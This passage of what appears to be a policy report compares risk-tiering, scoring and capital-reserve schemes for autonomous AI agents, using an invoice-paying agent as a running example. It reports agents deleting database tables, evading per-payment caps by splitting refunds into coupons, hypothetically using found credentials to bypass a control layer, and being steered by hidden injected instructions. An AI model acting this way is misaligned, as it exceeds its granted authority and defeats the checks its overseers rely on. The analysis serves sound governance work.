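Attacks link the errors most strongly, because hidden instructions in one document can affect everything the agent does after reading it. Nagaraj and Lee add that an attack can raise the chance of harmful actions, suppress detection and widen the agent's reach at once, so multiplying separate averages for the three factors gives too low an answer. In their simulation, attacks occurred in 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. They chose the simulation's parameters for illustration, and they acknowledge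 that nobody yet has reliable estimates of h from real deployments.

### When detection comes too late

Better detection and recovery can make many agents acceptable, but not, Nagaraj and Lee argue, when a harm is both irreversible and larger than the institution can tolerate. They divide financial harm into a recoverable part, which review and rollback can reduce almost to zero, and an irreversible part, which falls only if the designer makes the harmful action impossible. They set a limit on the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions, a measure banks call expected shortfall.

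In their example, an irreversible event happens in about 0.59% of sessions and costs at least $50,000 each time. Such events would make up about 59% of the worst 1% of sessions, so the average loss in those sessions is at least:

$50,000 × 0.0059 / 0.01 = $29,500

The institution in the example tolerates only $2,500. Perfect review and rollback of everything else would still leave it with a loss nearly twelve times too high. In general, an institution needs a preventive barrier if:

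θ × min(1, p / (1 − τ)) > B

Here θ is the smallest loss from an irreversible event, p is its probability per session, B is the tolerance, and 1 − τ is the share of worst sessions considered (1% in the example). A designer can make this calculation before building the agent. In the cheapest acceptable design that Nagaraj and Lee found, the barrier blocked about 99% of irreversible actions, even though prevention cost more per unit than either of the other two controls.

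The conclusion follows almost directly from Nagaraj and Lee's assumption that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. That is true of an accountant who reads the log the next morning, but not of a finance manager who must approve a payment before it leaves. Nagaraj and Lee in effect count the manager's approval as prevention, since one of their two examples of a barrier is sending irreversible actions through a separate path with its own authorisation. The other is a permission that the agent cannot hold.

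The argument is also stronger for a single large loss than for a series of small ones. Detection comes too late to recover a payment that a fraudster has already withdrawn, but it can stop the next day's payments. Daily reconciliation would cut the invoice agent's maximum loss from €100,000 to €20,000 without making any payment reversible. If the company can bear a €20,000 loss, the daily cap is a sufficient barrier.

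### Hours of difficulty and hours alone

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This measure differs from autonomy duration. Kinniment and colleagues put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025.

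The time horizon measures a model's capability, so it can't be used to measure autonomy duration, which is part of what the deployer has granted. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model could therefore finish in one working day a task that takes a person 27 hours, and its user could still require it to ask before every step. The invoice agent does work that might take a clerk a few minutes per invoice, but it runs all night with nobody watching.

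A long horizon doesn't justify a long grant either. A model fails half of the tasks at its 50% horizon. METR (2026) warns that this horizon doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task, because some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Its examples are tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify, which could include paying invoices from unfamiliar suppliers.

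Hours are a rough unit for measuring time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible systematic errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is better established than any particular number of hours. A regulator who used the horizon to set the permitted time between checks would be relying on the less certain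 of the two measurements.

### How long people leave agents alone

Anthropic's study of autonomy in practice, published in February 2026, has some of the best field data on how long agents actually run. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and time each turn, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Anthropic also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) from the thousands of customers who build their own products on its models. Claude classified these calls because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them.

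The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' trust and choice of tasks mattered as well as capability. At the time, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. Anthropic concludes that users let models do less than the models can handle, although it concedes that the two measures aren't directly comparable.

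These running times are probably out of date, because Anthropic made its automated check the default in August 2026, partly so that users could leave the agent working for hours. A quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

The larger sample contains no running times, because Anthropic couldn't link one customer's separate calls into a session. So a regulator can't learn from the study how long agents like the invoice agent typically run between checks. The deployer would have to supply that from its own logs.

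Only 0.8% of the calls in the sample appeared to be irreversible, while 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The 0.8% is a share of actions, almost half of which were in software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times. An agent that took 1,000 actions at the average rate would take eight irreversible ones. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of agents that can do something irreversible, which is the share that matters for a tier based on authority.

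Humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

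### A person who approves everything

In the experiment described earlier, Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their permission prompts. If 0.1% of an agent's actions would be harmful, and a person reviews every action and stops harmful ones as often as the testers did, the error formula gives a 58% chance of at least one harmful error in 1,000 actions, compared with 63% without review. At the 5% refusal rate that testers showed after fifty or more prompts, the chance is 61%.

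A person who approves everything leaves it at 63%. That person may still matter for deciding who is liable, but their approvals shouldn't reset the measure of how long the agent has acted autonomously.

A regulator can't tell from the approval rate alone whether a reviewer is approving actions without checking them. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions, which is more than the 97% that Claude Code's users approve. The regulator would learn more by planting errors and measuring how many the reviewer catches.

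Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same planted commands. If it did as well on real errors, the chance of at least one harmful error in 1,000 actions would be about 10%. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't make people behave safely, but notes that the automated check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. In sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was less common with the automated check (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Users weren't assigned to the two modes at random, so other differences between the sessions may explain part of the gap. Although the automated check lowers the error rate, an agent that relies on it for eight hours has still run for eight hours without human supervision.

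In its February study, Anthropic advises governments not to require a person to approve every action, and argues that people should instead be able to monitor and intervene. The company sells agents and would benefit if governments followed this advice, but its data on approvals support the case against requiring them for every action. Monitoring works when a long task gradually goes wrong. It would not have helped PocketOS, because the deletion took nine seconds, which is too fast for anyone to interrupt.

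Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would be a reasonable compromise. At Anthropic's average rate, an agent taking 1,000 actions would ask for approval about eight times, and the person might read eight requests more carefully than a thousand. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so asking less often would not by itself make approval reliable.

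## Combining the dimensions into a score and a tier

Spending limits, access, irreversibility and time without supervision are measured in different units, but a law has to assign each agent to one tier. Most published schemes grade an agent on each dimension, often from 1 to 3, and combine the grades into a composite score. The method of combining them can matter more than the grades themselves. One scheme puts the invoice agent in its top tier, while another leaves it well below the threshold for extra controls.

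### Add, average, multiply or take the worst

Adding grades counts a point on every dimension equally, unless the designer weights the dimensions differently. A sum also grows with the number of items, so an agent with sixty harmless tools can outscore an agent with one dangerous tool.

Averaging the grades removes the effect of how many dimensions there are, but it lets good grades offset bad ones. An agent that can send money anywhere may still get a moderate average because it has no memory and sees no confidential data.

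Multiplying the grades lets each dimension scale the others, so a low grade for autonomy offsets much of a high grade for impact. This is reasonable if a person checks each payment, but wrong if they approve everything by reflex.

If an agent's overall grade is its worst grade on any dimension, milder grades on the other dimensions can't offset a severe one. But an agent that is severe on one dimension then gets the same overall grade as an agent that is severe on all of them.

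Adding, averaging and multiplying also need numbers that support arithmetic. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that risk grades usually don't, because they are ordinal. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 stand for "low", "medium" and "high", which can be ranked but not averaged.

An agent with grades of 2 and 2 on two dimensions has the same average as an agent with grades of 1 and 3. If the designer had called the top grade 5 instead of 3, the second agent would look riskier. If the designer had called the middle grade 2.5 instead of 2, the first would. The order of the grades is the same in every version, so the result changes only because the designer chose different numbers.

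Grades can also reverse the true order of two risks. In an example that Krisper repeats, based on a US military standard, one fuel tank spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. The standard would arguably rate the first a medium risk, because each spill is negligible, and the second a high risk, even though the first tank loses 52.5 pounds a week. An agent that makes thousands of payments could similarly get too low a grade because each payment is small.

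Engineers have long multiplied grades for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection into a "risk priority number". The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns radiation treatment, uses this method but concedes that the multiplication lacks formal validity and that averaging the grades of several raters isn't justified either. Very different risks can also get the same number. A rare catastrophe graded 10, 1 and 5 scores 50, and so does a frequent nuisance graded 2, 5 and 5. Multiplication is valid in the expected-harm formula of Nagaraj and Lee, described earlier, because its terms are probabilities and amounts of money.

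Of the four methods, only taking the worst grade requires no more than that the grades within each dimension be ordered. It still assumes that grades are comparable across dimensions, so that a 3 for confidentiality is about as serious as a 3 for irreversibility.

A designer can also publish a second number beside the average. *AURA* (2025), a framework for scoring an agent's actions, includes an optional measure of how concentrated the risk is. This measure distinguishes an agent whose risks are all low from one whose average is low despite one or two severe risks. A regulator would still have to decide how to use the two numbers to assign a tier.

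### ARC

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* grades twelve dimensions from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The invoice agent's grades below are for the worst plausible case, such as a payment to a fraudster.

| Dimension | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | Works overnight with no real-time oversight |
| Decision scope | 1 | Decides only which invoices to pay |
| Temporal coupling | 1 | Each payment is separate |
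| Action authority | 3 | Executes transactions |
| System reach | 3 | Uses an outside bank's payment service |
| Blast radius | 2 | A loss would fall mainly on one department's budget |
| Persistence | 2 | Remembers the night's work |
| Reversibility | 3 | A fraudster won't return the money |
| Control authority | 1 | Supervises no other agents |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | Reads confidential invoices and accounts |
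| Aggregation risk | 1 | Doesn't combine records to infer anything new |
| Data egress paths | 2 | Sends payment orders and writes a log |

The grades add up to 24, an average of 2.0. Some are debatable, but the agent is clearly in the high tier, because a single 3 is enough and "full transaction execution authority" scores a 3 for action authority on the rubric.

ARC has three rules for assigning tiers:

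- **Low:** every grade is 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- **Medium:** the highest grade is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- **High:** any grade is 3, or the agent is at level 5 on the autonomy scale of Feng and colleagues.

Under these rules, the average never changes the tier, although ARC's designers say it helps to separate the low tier from the medium one. An average of 1.5 requires at least one grade of 2 or 3, and that grade has already fixed the tier. ARC therefore uses the worst grade to set the tier, though an autonomy level can still raise it. Because the average is only reported alongside the result, ARC avoids the problem with arithmetic on ordinal grades.

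The rules also leave the low tier almost empty. Twelve dimensions with three grades each allow 531,441 combinations, of which one leads to the low tier, 4,095 to the medium tier and 527,345 to the high tier. Real agents aren't spread evenly over these combinations, but ARC's examples show the same tendency. Of seven typical agents, four are in the high tier, three in the medium and none in the low. Even a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types is in the medium tier, because it remembers the session and may see confidential code. According to another part of the same paper, such a tool should be in the low tier.

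ARC's example of a transaction agent is only in the medium tier. The paper describes these agents as able to execute purchases and payments, which should earn a 3 for action authority. The example gives them a 1, the grade for an agent that can only read or advise. It also gives them a 1 for reversibility, which means their actions are fully reversible. Correcting the action authority grade alone would move the agent up to the high tier. A company that wants fewer duties can depart from the rubric just as far as ARC's own example does.

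The grade for action authority doesn't depend on the size of a payment. An agent that may spend €20 and one that may spend €20 million both get a 3, because both execute transactions. The grade for blast radius might separate them, but both are already in the high tier before that grade is counted. The memo agent is also in the high tier if it has a standing instruction to write a memo each evening, because that puts it at autonomy level 5. This is ARC's main weakness for a regulator, since it correctly puts the invoice agent in the high tier but gives the same tier to an agent whose drafts a colleague can throw away.

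### The Agentic Risk Score

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose a weighted average of four grades, each from 1 to 3:

ARS = w_A·A + w_R·R + w_B·B + w_M·M

A is autonomy, R is reversibility, B is blast radius and M is the "policy mutability rate", or how often the system's way of making decisions changes. Each institution chooses its own weights, which add up to 1. A system that scores 2.5 or more would need engineering controls, such as monitoring for changes in behaviour and a switch that stops the agent. Aldridge and Krawciw call this threshold provisional.

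The direction of the reversibility scale needs checking before anyone uses the formula. A high grade for autonomy or blast radius means more risk, but Aldridge and Krawciw mostly use a high R to mean that actions are easier to undo. They give an agent that blocks suspected card fraud an R of 1 because the harm of declining an honest customer's purchase can't be undone. The formula adds R without reversing it, so an agent whose actions are harder to undo gets a lower risk score. They aren't fully consistent, though, since they also describe a hedge fund's reversibility as "impaired" at 2 to 3.

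For the invoice agent, the grades with equal weights are:

| Dimension | Scale as published | Reversibility scale turned round |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 3 |
| Blast radius | 1 | 1 |
| Policy mutability | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **2.0** |

Blast radius is 1 because Aldridge and Krawciw use 2 for harm to a whole firm. Mutability is 1, assuming the company keeps the agent on one version of its model. If the model's supplier can update it without asking the company, the grade should probably be 2, which would add 0.25 to either average.

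The score is below 2.5 in every case. An agent that pays out money all night, with nobody watching and no reliable way to recover it, would not need the controls, because its low grades for blast radius and mutability offset the high ones. With the scale reversed, autonomy and reversibility would together need at least three quarters of the total weight for the agent to reach the threshold, and an institution that sets its own weights has no reason to choose such weights.

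The reversed scale also matters for the card-fraud agent. Its published grades are 3 for autonomy, 1 for reversibility, and 2 to 3 for each of the other two dimensions. With equal weights it scores between 2.0 and 2.5, so it reaches the threshold only if both uncertain grades are 3. Turning the reversibility scale round raises the score to between 2.5 and 3.0, so the agent always needs the controls.

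Aldridge and Krawciw handle money outside the score. They propose one ceiling on any single action an agent takes alone and another on the total over a rolling period, with a person approving anything above the first. The invoice agent's limits of €2,000 and €20,000 are examples. They also suggest a lower ceiling for an agent that is more autonomous and whose actions are harder to undo. The grades therefore help set the ceiling, whereas a regulator assigning tiers would want the reverse. The arrangement makes sense inside a bank that controls both, but a regulator could rank two agents whose ceilings differ a thousandfold only through a three-point grade for blast radius.

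### Recursive Governance

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, combine multiplication with a weighted sum. Their score for a financial institution's agents is:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is impact, from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the sum of the weights of the agent's tools, up to a maximum of 20. A tool counts 0.5 if it reads internal data, 1 if it reads from an outside service, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes, and 5 if it makes irreversible changes. The highest possible score is 38. A score of at least 28.5 puts an agent in Tier 1, the top tier here, and a lower score of at least 15.2 puts it in Tier 2.

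The invoice agent has an autonomy grade of 5. It has two tools that read internal data and one that sends payments, so T is 6 and the score is 3I + 2.4. The agent is in the lowest tier if its impact grade, I, is 4 or less, in the middle tier from 5 to 8, and in the top tier at 9 or 10.

The guidance on impact supports very different grades for the invoice agent. Narayanan and Nagaraj define impact as the maximum potential harm, and €20,000 a day is a small sum for a bank, which suggests a low grade. But their example of a 10 is an agent that can write directly to a trading system with no human confirmation, and the invoice agent differs from it only in the amounts. The manager of the business line chooses the grade and the chief risk officer countersigns it. The tool weights don't help, because a wire transfer counts 5 whether the agent may send €20 or €20 million.

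The limit on T is meant to stop a long list of harmless tools from inflating the score. It works in the clearest case, an agent with 60 read-only tools, which is one of 17 invented for Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation. That agent scores 9.2 and stays in the lowest tier, whereas a simple sum would have given it 32.

But they go further and say that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, which is wrong for agents near a boundary. An agent with an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 4 scores 24 without tools, which puts it in the middle tier. Adding 23 tools that only read internal data raises its score to 28.6 and moves it to the top tier. The formula does limit tools to 8 points, too few to lift an agent out of the lowest tier unless its impact and autonomy also contribute.

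The tool term often decides the tier in the simulation as well. The agent that reports on a bank's capital has the same impact and autonomy as the one just described, and reaches the top tier only because its tools add 5 points. By the same calculation, tools raise the tier of seven of the 17 agents. This may be appropriate where the tools are dangerous, but it makes the weights of 0.5 to 5 more important than they appear.

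### The worst of three, one action at a time

Shi and colleagues take the maximum. In their survey of agent security, the risk of an action is:

R_P = max(r_conf, r_rev, r_scope)

The three terms are the confidentiality of the data, the irreversibility of the action, and how far its effects could spread. Shi and colleagues leave out likelihood because they want a bound on the harm. They divide a measure of trust in the agent's information and plan by this risk. The software allows the action if the result is high enough, requires the user to confirm it if the result is marginal, and blocks it if the result is low.

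Shi and colleagues illustrate the method with a phone assistant that tapped the screen every 50 milliseconds to buy scarce tickets. Payment and messaging services took it for a bot and froze users' accounts. They assign the action a risk of 0.9 because it involves payments, and a trust of 0.18, mainly because no human taps that fast. The ratio of trust to risk is 0.2, far below the threshold of 1.2, so their system would have blocked the taps.

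The numbers are their own judgements, and they have the odd consequence that no action with a risk of 0.9 could ever go ahead without at least asking the user. Even with perfect trust, the ratio would be 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11, which is still below 1.2. A rule that payments need confirmation would give the same result without the arithmetic.

This method suits software that decides on one action at a time. It works less well for assigning a tier, because the formula doesn't add up the invoice agent's payments. A regulator could base the tier on the riskiest action the agent may perform, but that would grade the invoice agent on a single payment and ignore its daily limit.

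### Raters, incidents and weights

If a score decides which law applies to an agent, different people scoring that agent should get the same result. ARC's designers acknowledge that users may interpret the rubric differently. They report no test of how often this happens, though two studies of similar scores give some idea.

The more encouraging study, *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), had eight people use AIVSS, an existing scoring system, to rate threats to Google's payment protocol for agents. Each person filled in 21 items per threat without seeing the resulting score. Their answers led to the same severity band as the original rater's in 111 of 120 ratings, or 92.5%. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. Raters can also disagree about several items and still reach the same band. The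 result shows that detailed instructions can make bands repeatable, at least for security threats.

Agreement on individual grades was weaker in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026). Two assessors graded 30 security controls from 0 to 3, choosing the same grade 60% of the time and coming within one grade 96.7% of the time. They disagreed mostly where a document described a control but nothing showed that software enforced it. The same problem would arise with an agent whose spending cap appears only in a company policy. Agreement within one grade is good enough for an average, but under ARC the difference between a 2 and a 3 on a single dimension can decide the tier.

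Repeatable scores can still be wrong, so a regulator would also want to know whether agents with higher scores cause more harm. None of the four schemes provides evidence of this. Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation shows how a failure in one invented agent spreads to others, but it doesn't test the score. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to agents, comes closest to a link with real events. Its characteristics come partly from 30 reported incidents, which two language models coded alongside 23 taxonomies and governance frameworks. That is a sensible way to choose what to grade, but it doesn't show that agents with worse grades are more likely to have incidents, because it includes no comparison with incident-free agents.

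Aldridge and Krawciw grade two cases that went wrong, which allows a very small test. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay, and a tribunal ordered it to pay him $812.02. With equal weights, the chatbot scores between 1.25 and 1.75. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by people, scores between 1.75 and 2.0. Its reported assets fell from about $45 billion to about $10 billion within weeks in July 2026. Both scores are below 2.5, even if the reversibility scale is reversed. Two cases prove little, especially as one involved a small sum and the other no AI agent. But Aldridge and Krawciw argue that a score based only on autonomy and mutability would have missed the hedge fund, and with equal weights their full score misses it too.

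The weights have no better support. Aldridge and Krawciw leave them to each institution. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose theirs for the simulation, and say that a real system should calibrate the limit on tools against operating data. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), which scores add-on "skills" for agents on five dimensions, does give reasons for its weights. Irreversibility gets 1.5, where three other dimensions get 2, because it makes an attack worse but isn't itself a way to attack. A skill with the worst grade for irreversibility and zeros elsewhere therefore scores 1.7 out of 10, and is labeled "benign". This is defensible for finding malicious skills, but it would be a poor guide to accidents like the PocketOS deletion, which involved no attacker.

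### The case for a rough score

Most of these scores are not presented as precise. Aldridge and Krawciw call theirs "a triage instrument, not a validated risk metric", meant to help an institution decide which systems to look at first. They argue that many institutions now do no such triage. In their informal LinkedIn poll in May 2026, 88% of finance professionals said their institution had no working governance framework for AI agents. Respondents were self-selected, so the figure is only a rough indication. Public filings support the general point. Of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI, only 24 also disclosed a formal policy for governing it.

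ARC's designers argue that existing frameworks leave organisations unsure which requirements apply to an agent, and that a fixed set of questions gives them an assessment they can repeat when the agent changes. They also defend the strictness of their rules, arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one and that early warning gives developers time to build safeguards. They concede that this strictness could discourage useful tools, and mention that software for transcribing medical consultations went ahead in Britain's National Health Service despite its high-risk features.

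A score can be useful inside a company even if the total means nothing, because somebody who has to grade the invoice agent on twelve dimensions will notice that it uses an outside bank and that nobody watches it at night. If the score is wrong, a manager can overrule it.

A regulatory tier has to meet a higher standard, because it may require a deployer to pay for an audit, which gives the deployer a reason to dispute every grade. The individual grades would be more useful to a regulator than the total, since each refers to a checkable fact. For the invoice agent, a rule covering any agent that can send payments without approval would give the same result as ARC with one question instead of twelve. It would also share ARC's fault of ignoring how much the agent can spend.

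Krisper doubts that rough grades are better than nothing, and cites work by the risk analyst Anthony Cox showing that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. That could easily apply to agents if deployers let them make small payments often and large ones rarely. Krisper would replace the grades with estimated ranges of actual losses and their probabilities. Those estimates can also be wrong, but for a payment agent they would be in euros, so a €20 cap and a €20 million cap could no longer get the same grade.

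## Pricing authority by the capital needed to cover it

Insurers and bank supervisors already measure risk in money instead of grades. A bank must hold capital against possible losses on its loans and trades. According to *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026), European solvency rules likewise stop an insurer from accepting more risk than its capital can support.

Capital amounts could rank agents much more finely than grades from 1 to 3, and a regulator could add the amounts up across different actions.

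Chen (2026), an insurance researcher at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, applies this idea to agents in *Insuring Every Action*. Chen puts a layer of software between the model and its tools, so the model can only propose actions. The software classifies each proposed action, calculates how much capital to set aside for it, and allows it if enough of the budget remains.

### Seven classes of action

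The software puts each action in the first class in this table that fits:

| Class | What the action does | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| External commitment | Binds an outside party, such as the recipient of an email | Pass it to a person |
| High monetary | Moves more money than a set cap | Draft it for approval |
| Low monetary | Moves money, up to the cap | The action itself |
| Destructive | Overwrites or removes data irreversibly | Log the proposal |
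| Modifying write | Changes existing data reversibly | Show the change without making it |
| Additive write | Only adds data | The action itself |
| Read-only | Changes nothing | The action itself |

The safe default is what happens if the budget can't cover an action. The contract fixes it in advance so that a deployer can't pick a convenient one. For three classes of action, the safe default is the action itself, because the contract approves these actions beforehand and charges nothing for them.

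For the other four classes, the charge is:

reserve = ρ(loss if the action goes ahead) − ρ(loss under the safe default) + q

Here ρ is a risk measure that weights large losses more heavily than an average does, and q is a margin for error in the estimate. For a payment, the reserve covers the extra risk of sending the money instead of drafting the payment and waiting for approval.

If the action goes ahead, the software deducts the reserve from the budget and doesn't return it, even if nothing goes wrong. Total losses then stay within total reserves with, say, 95% probability, provided each reserve is reliable enough. Over 100 actions, splitting the remaining 5% equally allows each reserve a 0.05% chance of falling short, so each must cover its action's loss 99.95% of the time. Estimating such rare losses takes either a lot of data or a very good simulator.

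### How much authority a budget releases

The Authority Frontier is a curve that shows what share of an agent's proposed actions a given budget allows. For a budget B, it is the average over many runs of:

A(B) = weight of the priced actions that go ahead / weight of all priced actions proposed

The weights can reflect an action's class and size, or be equal for all actions. Capital@50 is the smallest budget at which the curve reaches 50%.

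Suppose an agent proposes two equally weighted actions, one with a reserve of 100 and one with a reserve of 900. A budget of 100 releases half of the agent's authority, so its Capital@50 is 100. This figure does not reflect the more dangerous action.

Chen measured the curve in four environments. In the first, three models each attempted four database maintenance scenarios 30 times, and Chen replayed the 360 runs with different budgets. The second simulates five customer service scenarios involving refunds and similar requests. The other two use published records of GPT-4o handling retail and airline customers in τ-bench, a public test of agents.

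| Environment | Runs or scenarios | Mean reserve to allow everything | Capital@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 5 | 520 | 289 |
| Retail | 30 | 400 | 576 |
| Airline | 30 | 1,032 | 1,014 |
| Database | 360 | 9,602 | 6,457 |

(In one passage Chen writes that the database runs never reached 50% within the tested budgets. The same passage gives a maximum of 55%, so the figure in the table is probably right.)

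Capital@50 varies by a factor of 22, and Chen notes that it rises with the irreversibility of each environment's most serious actions. But the two measures in the table rank the first two environments differently. Refunds need less capital than retail to cover half of the authority, but more, on average, to cover all of it. In retail, Capital@50 can exceed the mean because some runs need far more than others, up to 1,360 units. A regulator concerned with the worst actions would do better to use the full reserve than Capital@50.

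### What happened to losses

Without the software, the database runs lost between $988 and $1,226 on average, depending on the model. With it, they lost nothing at budgets up to 5,250 units. Raising the budget by 4%, from 6,250 to 6,500, increased the mean loss from $227 to $947, because the larger budget was just enough to cover deleting a whole table, which then happened in 53% of runs. Capital@50 in this environment is therefore little more than the budget needed to delete one table.

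In the refund simulator, a simpler control, a fixed cap on each action, released 75% of the weighted authority with a mean loss of $287. A budget of 700 units released 77% with a mean loss of $147. This is the best evidence in the paper that pricing actions works better than capping them, although it comes from five invented scenarios and a loss model that Chen also designed.

Chen then let three models work on a live database. Each model attempted two tasks, with five random seeds and five combinations of rules and budgets, for 150 runs in total. At a budget of 500 units, the software prevented every loss across 30 runs, as expected, because the budget was too small for any of the harmful actions.

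The models differed more in what they did after a refusal. On a task that tempted them to delete a table, GPT-5.4-mini made an average of 2.0 further priced proposals, DeepSeek-V3.1 made 1.4 and GPT-4.1-mini made 1.0. On a task about removing old rows, the order reversed, with GPT-4.1-mini at 2.4 and GPT-5.4-mini at 1.2. With five runs per model and task, these differences are only suggestive.

When Chen raised the budget to 6,500, both GPT models deleted the table in all five runs and lost $1,350 each time. DeepSeek deleted it in two of five, for a mean loss of $540. All three had the same authority, so a capital requirement based on authority alone would have been the same for each. These models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so their results are poor evidence of how current agents would behave.

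### Who sets the prices

The reserve units depend on choices in the contract. Deleting a table requires a reserve of about 6,359 units in the live test but 1,000 in Chen's stress tests. Two deployers could give identical agents very different figures unless a regulator published a standard price list, as bank supervisors do for common types of loan.

The curve also measures only what an agent proposed in a set of runs, which may be much less than its deployer allows. On a night with few invoices, the invoice agent's reserve would be small even though its authority had not changed. A regulator would need test runs in which the agent proposes as much as its deployer allows, or would have to price the deployer's limits directly.

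The monetary cap matters even more, and Chen didn't test the effect of changing it. Suppose the company sets the cap at €2,000 and the invoice agent's payments count as purely monetary. Every payment the agent may make is then in the free class, so the agent needs no reserve. If the payments instead count as external commitments, because they go to outside suppliers through a bank, every payment needs a reserve. Chen also classifies payments under the cap inconsistently, as free in the definitions but as priced in a summary of the refund environment.

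Reading adds nothing to the reserve in any environment. Chen keeps a separate budget for reading, meant for privacy reviews, but leaves privacy pricing to future work. The hospital agent that can read every medical record would therefore have a reserve of zero.

The software prices only the actions that pass through it. If the memo agent finds a password for the payment service and logs in directly, its actions there use up no reserve. Chen explicitly excludes stolen or leaked credentials from the method's scope.

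### Whether small payments escape

Under the original contract, small payments escape the reserve requirement. In Chen's stress test, a $500 refund was blocked because it needed a reserve of 675 and the budget was 500. But the agent gave away the same $500 with no reserve by issuing ten $50 coupons, each under the cap.

Chen's remedy is to charge for the running total, E, instead of each payment:

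Φ(E) = 1.5 × (E − 50), or zero if E is below 50

Each payment costs the difference between Φ after it and Φ before it. When we add up the costs, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final Φ minus the initial Φ. Ten coupons therefore cost 1.5 × 450 = 675, the same as the single refund. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proves this "no-splitting" result for any way of dividing up a total.

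A budget of 500 would still let seven of the ten coupons through before it ran out. Chen prevents this by pricing the whole group before paying any of it. That works if the software knows the payments belong together, but an agent that handles invoices as they arrive has no complete group to price.

The proof also applies only within a "boundary", the unit over which the contract adds up payments. In the coupon test, the boundary is one merchant's payments to one customer over a set period. An agent that gave a $50 coupon to each of 1,000 customers would give away $50,000 with no reserve, because the payments in each boundary would be at or below the free amount. Chen acknowledges that the result doesn't automatically stop a deployer from spreading payments across several sessions, related companies or other agents.

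*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) extends the proof to these cases by combining everything that one deployer controls. But the proof assumes that the insurer can see who controls each agent and that the deployer can't hide a connection. It shows that the calculation is correct once someone has found all the agents, but finding them is the hard part for a regulator.

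### Requiring reserves or insurance

A regulator could require a deployer to hold capital or buy insurance to cover the most its agent could lose. For the invoice agent, daily reconciliation would cut the requirement from €100,000 to €20,000. Neither figure depends on loss data.

Insurance needs more information because the insurer also has to estimate how likely a loss is. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose this formula:

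premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Exposure is how much a company uses its agents. The system factor adjusts for how the agent works, the sector factor for where it is used, and accumulation for the chance that one cause leads to losses for many customers. Trout works for an AI insurance firm and several co-authors work for insurers, so they have an interest in a larger market. But they acknowledge that public databases of AI incidents rarely record what an incident cost, and that loss records go out of date quickly as models change. In the meantime, they suggest using tests of the agent, including deliberate attacks that show how bad a failure could be.

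Trout and colleagues want a shared database that records each incident's estimated losses, the model and type of system involved, the kind of harm and the causes. To set premiums that rise with an agent's authority, insurers would also need to know the agent's permissions and limits at the time of the incident, and the same details for agents that had no incident. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will report near misses voluntarily, and call for mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. The EU's AI Act already requires some reports, but much of that information goes only to the authorities.

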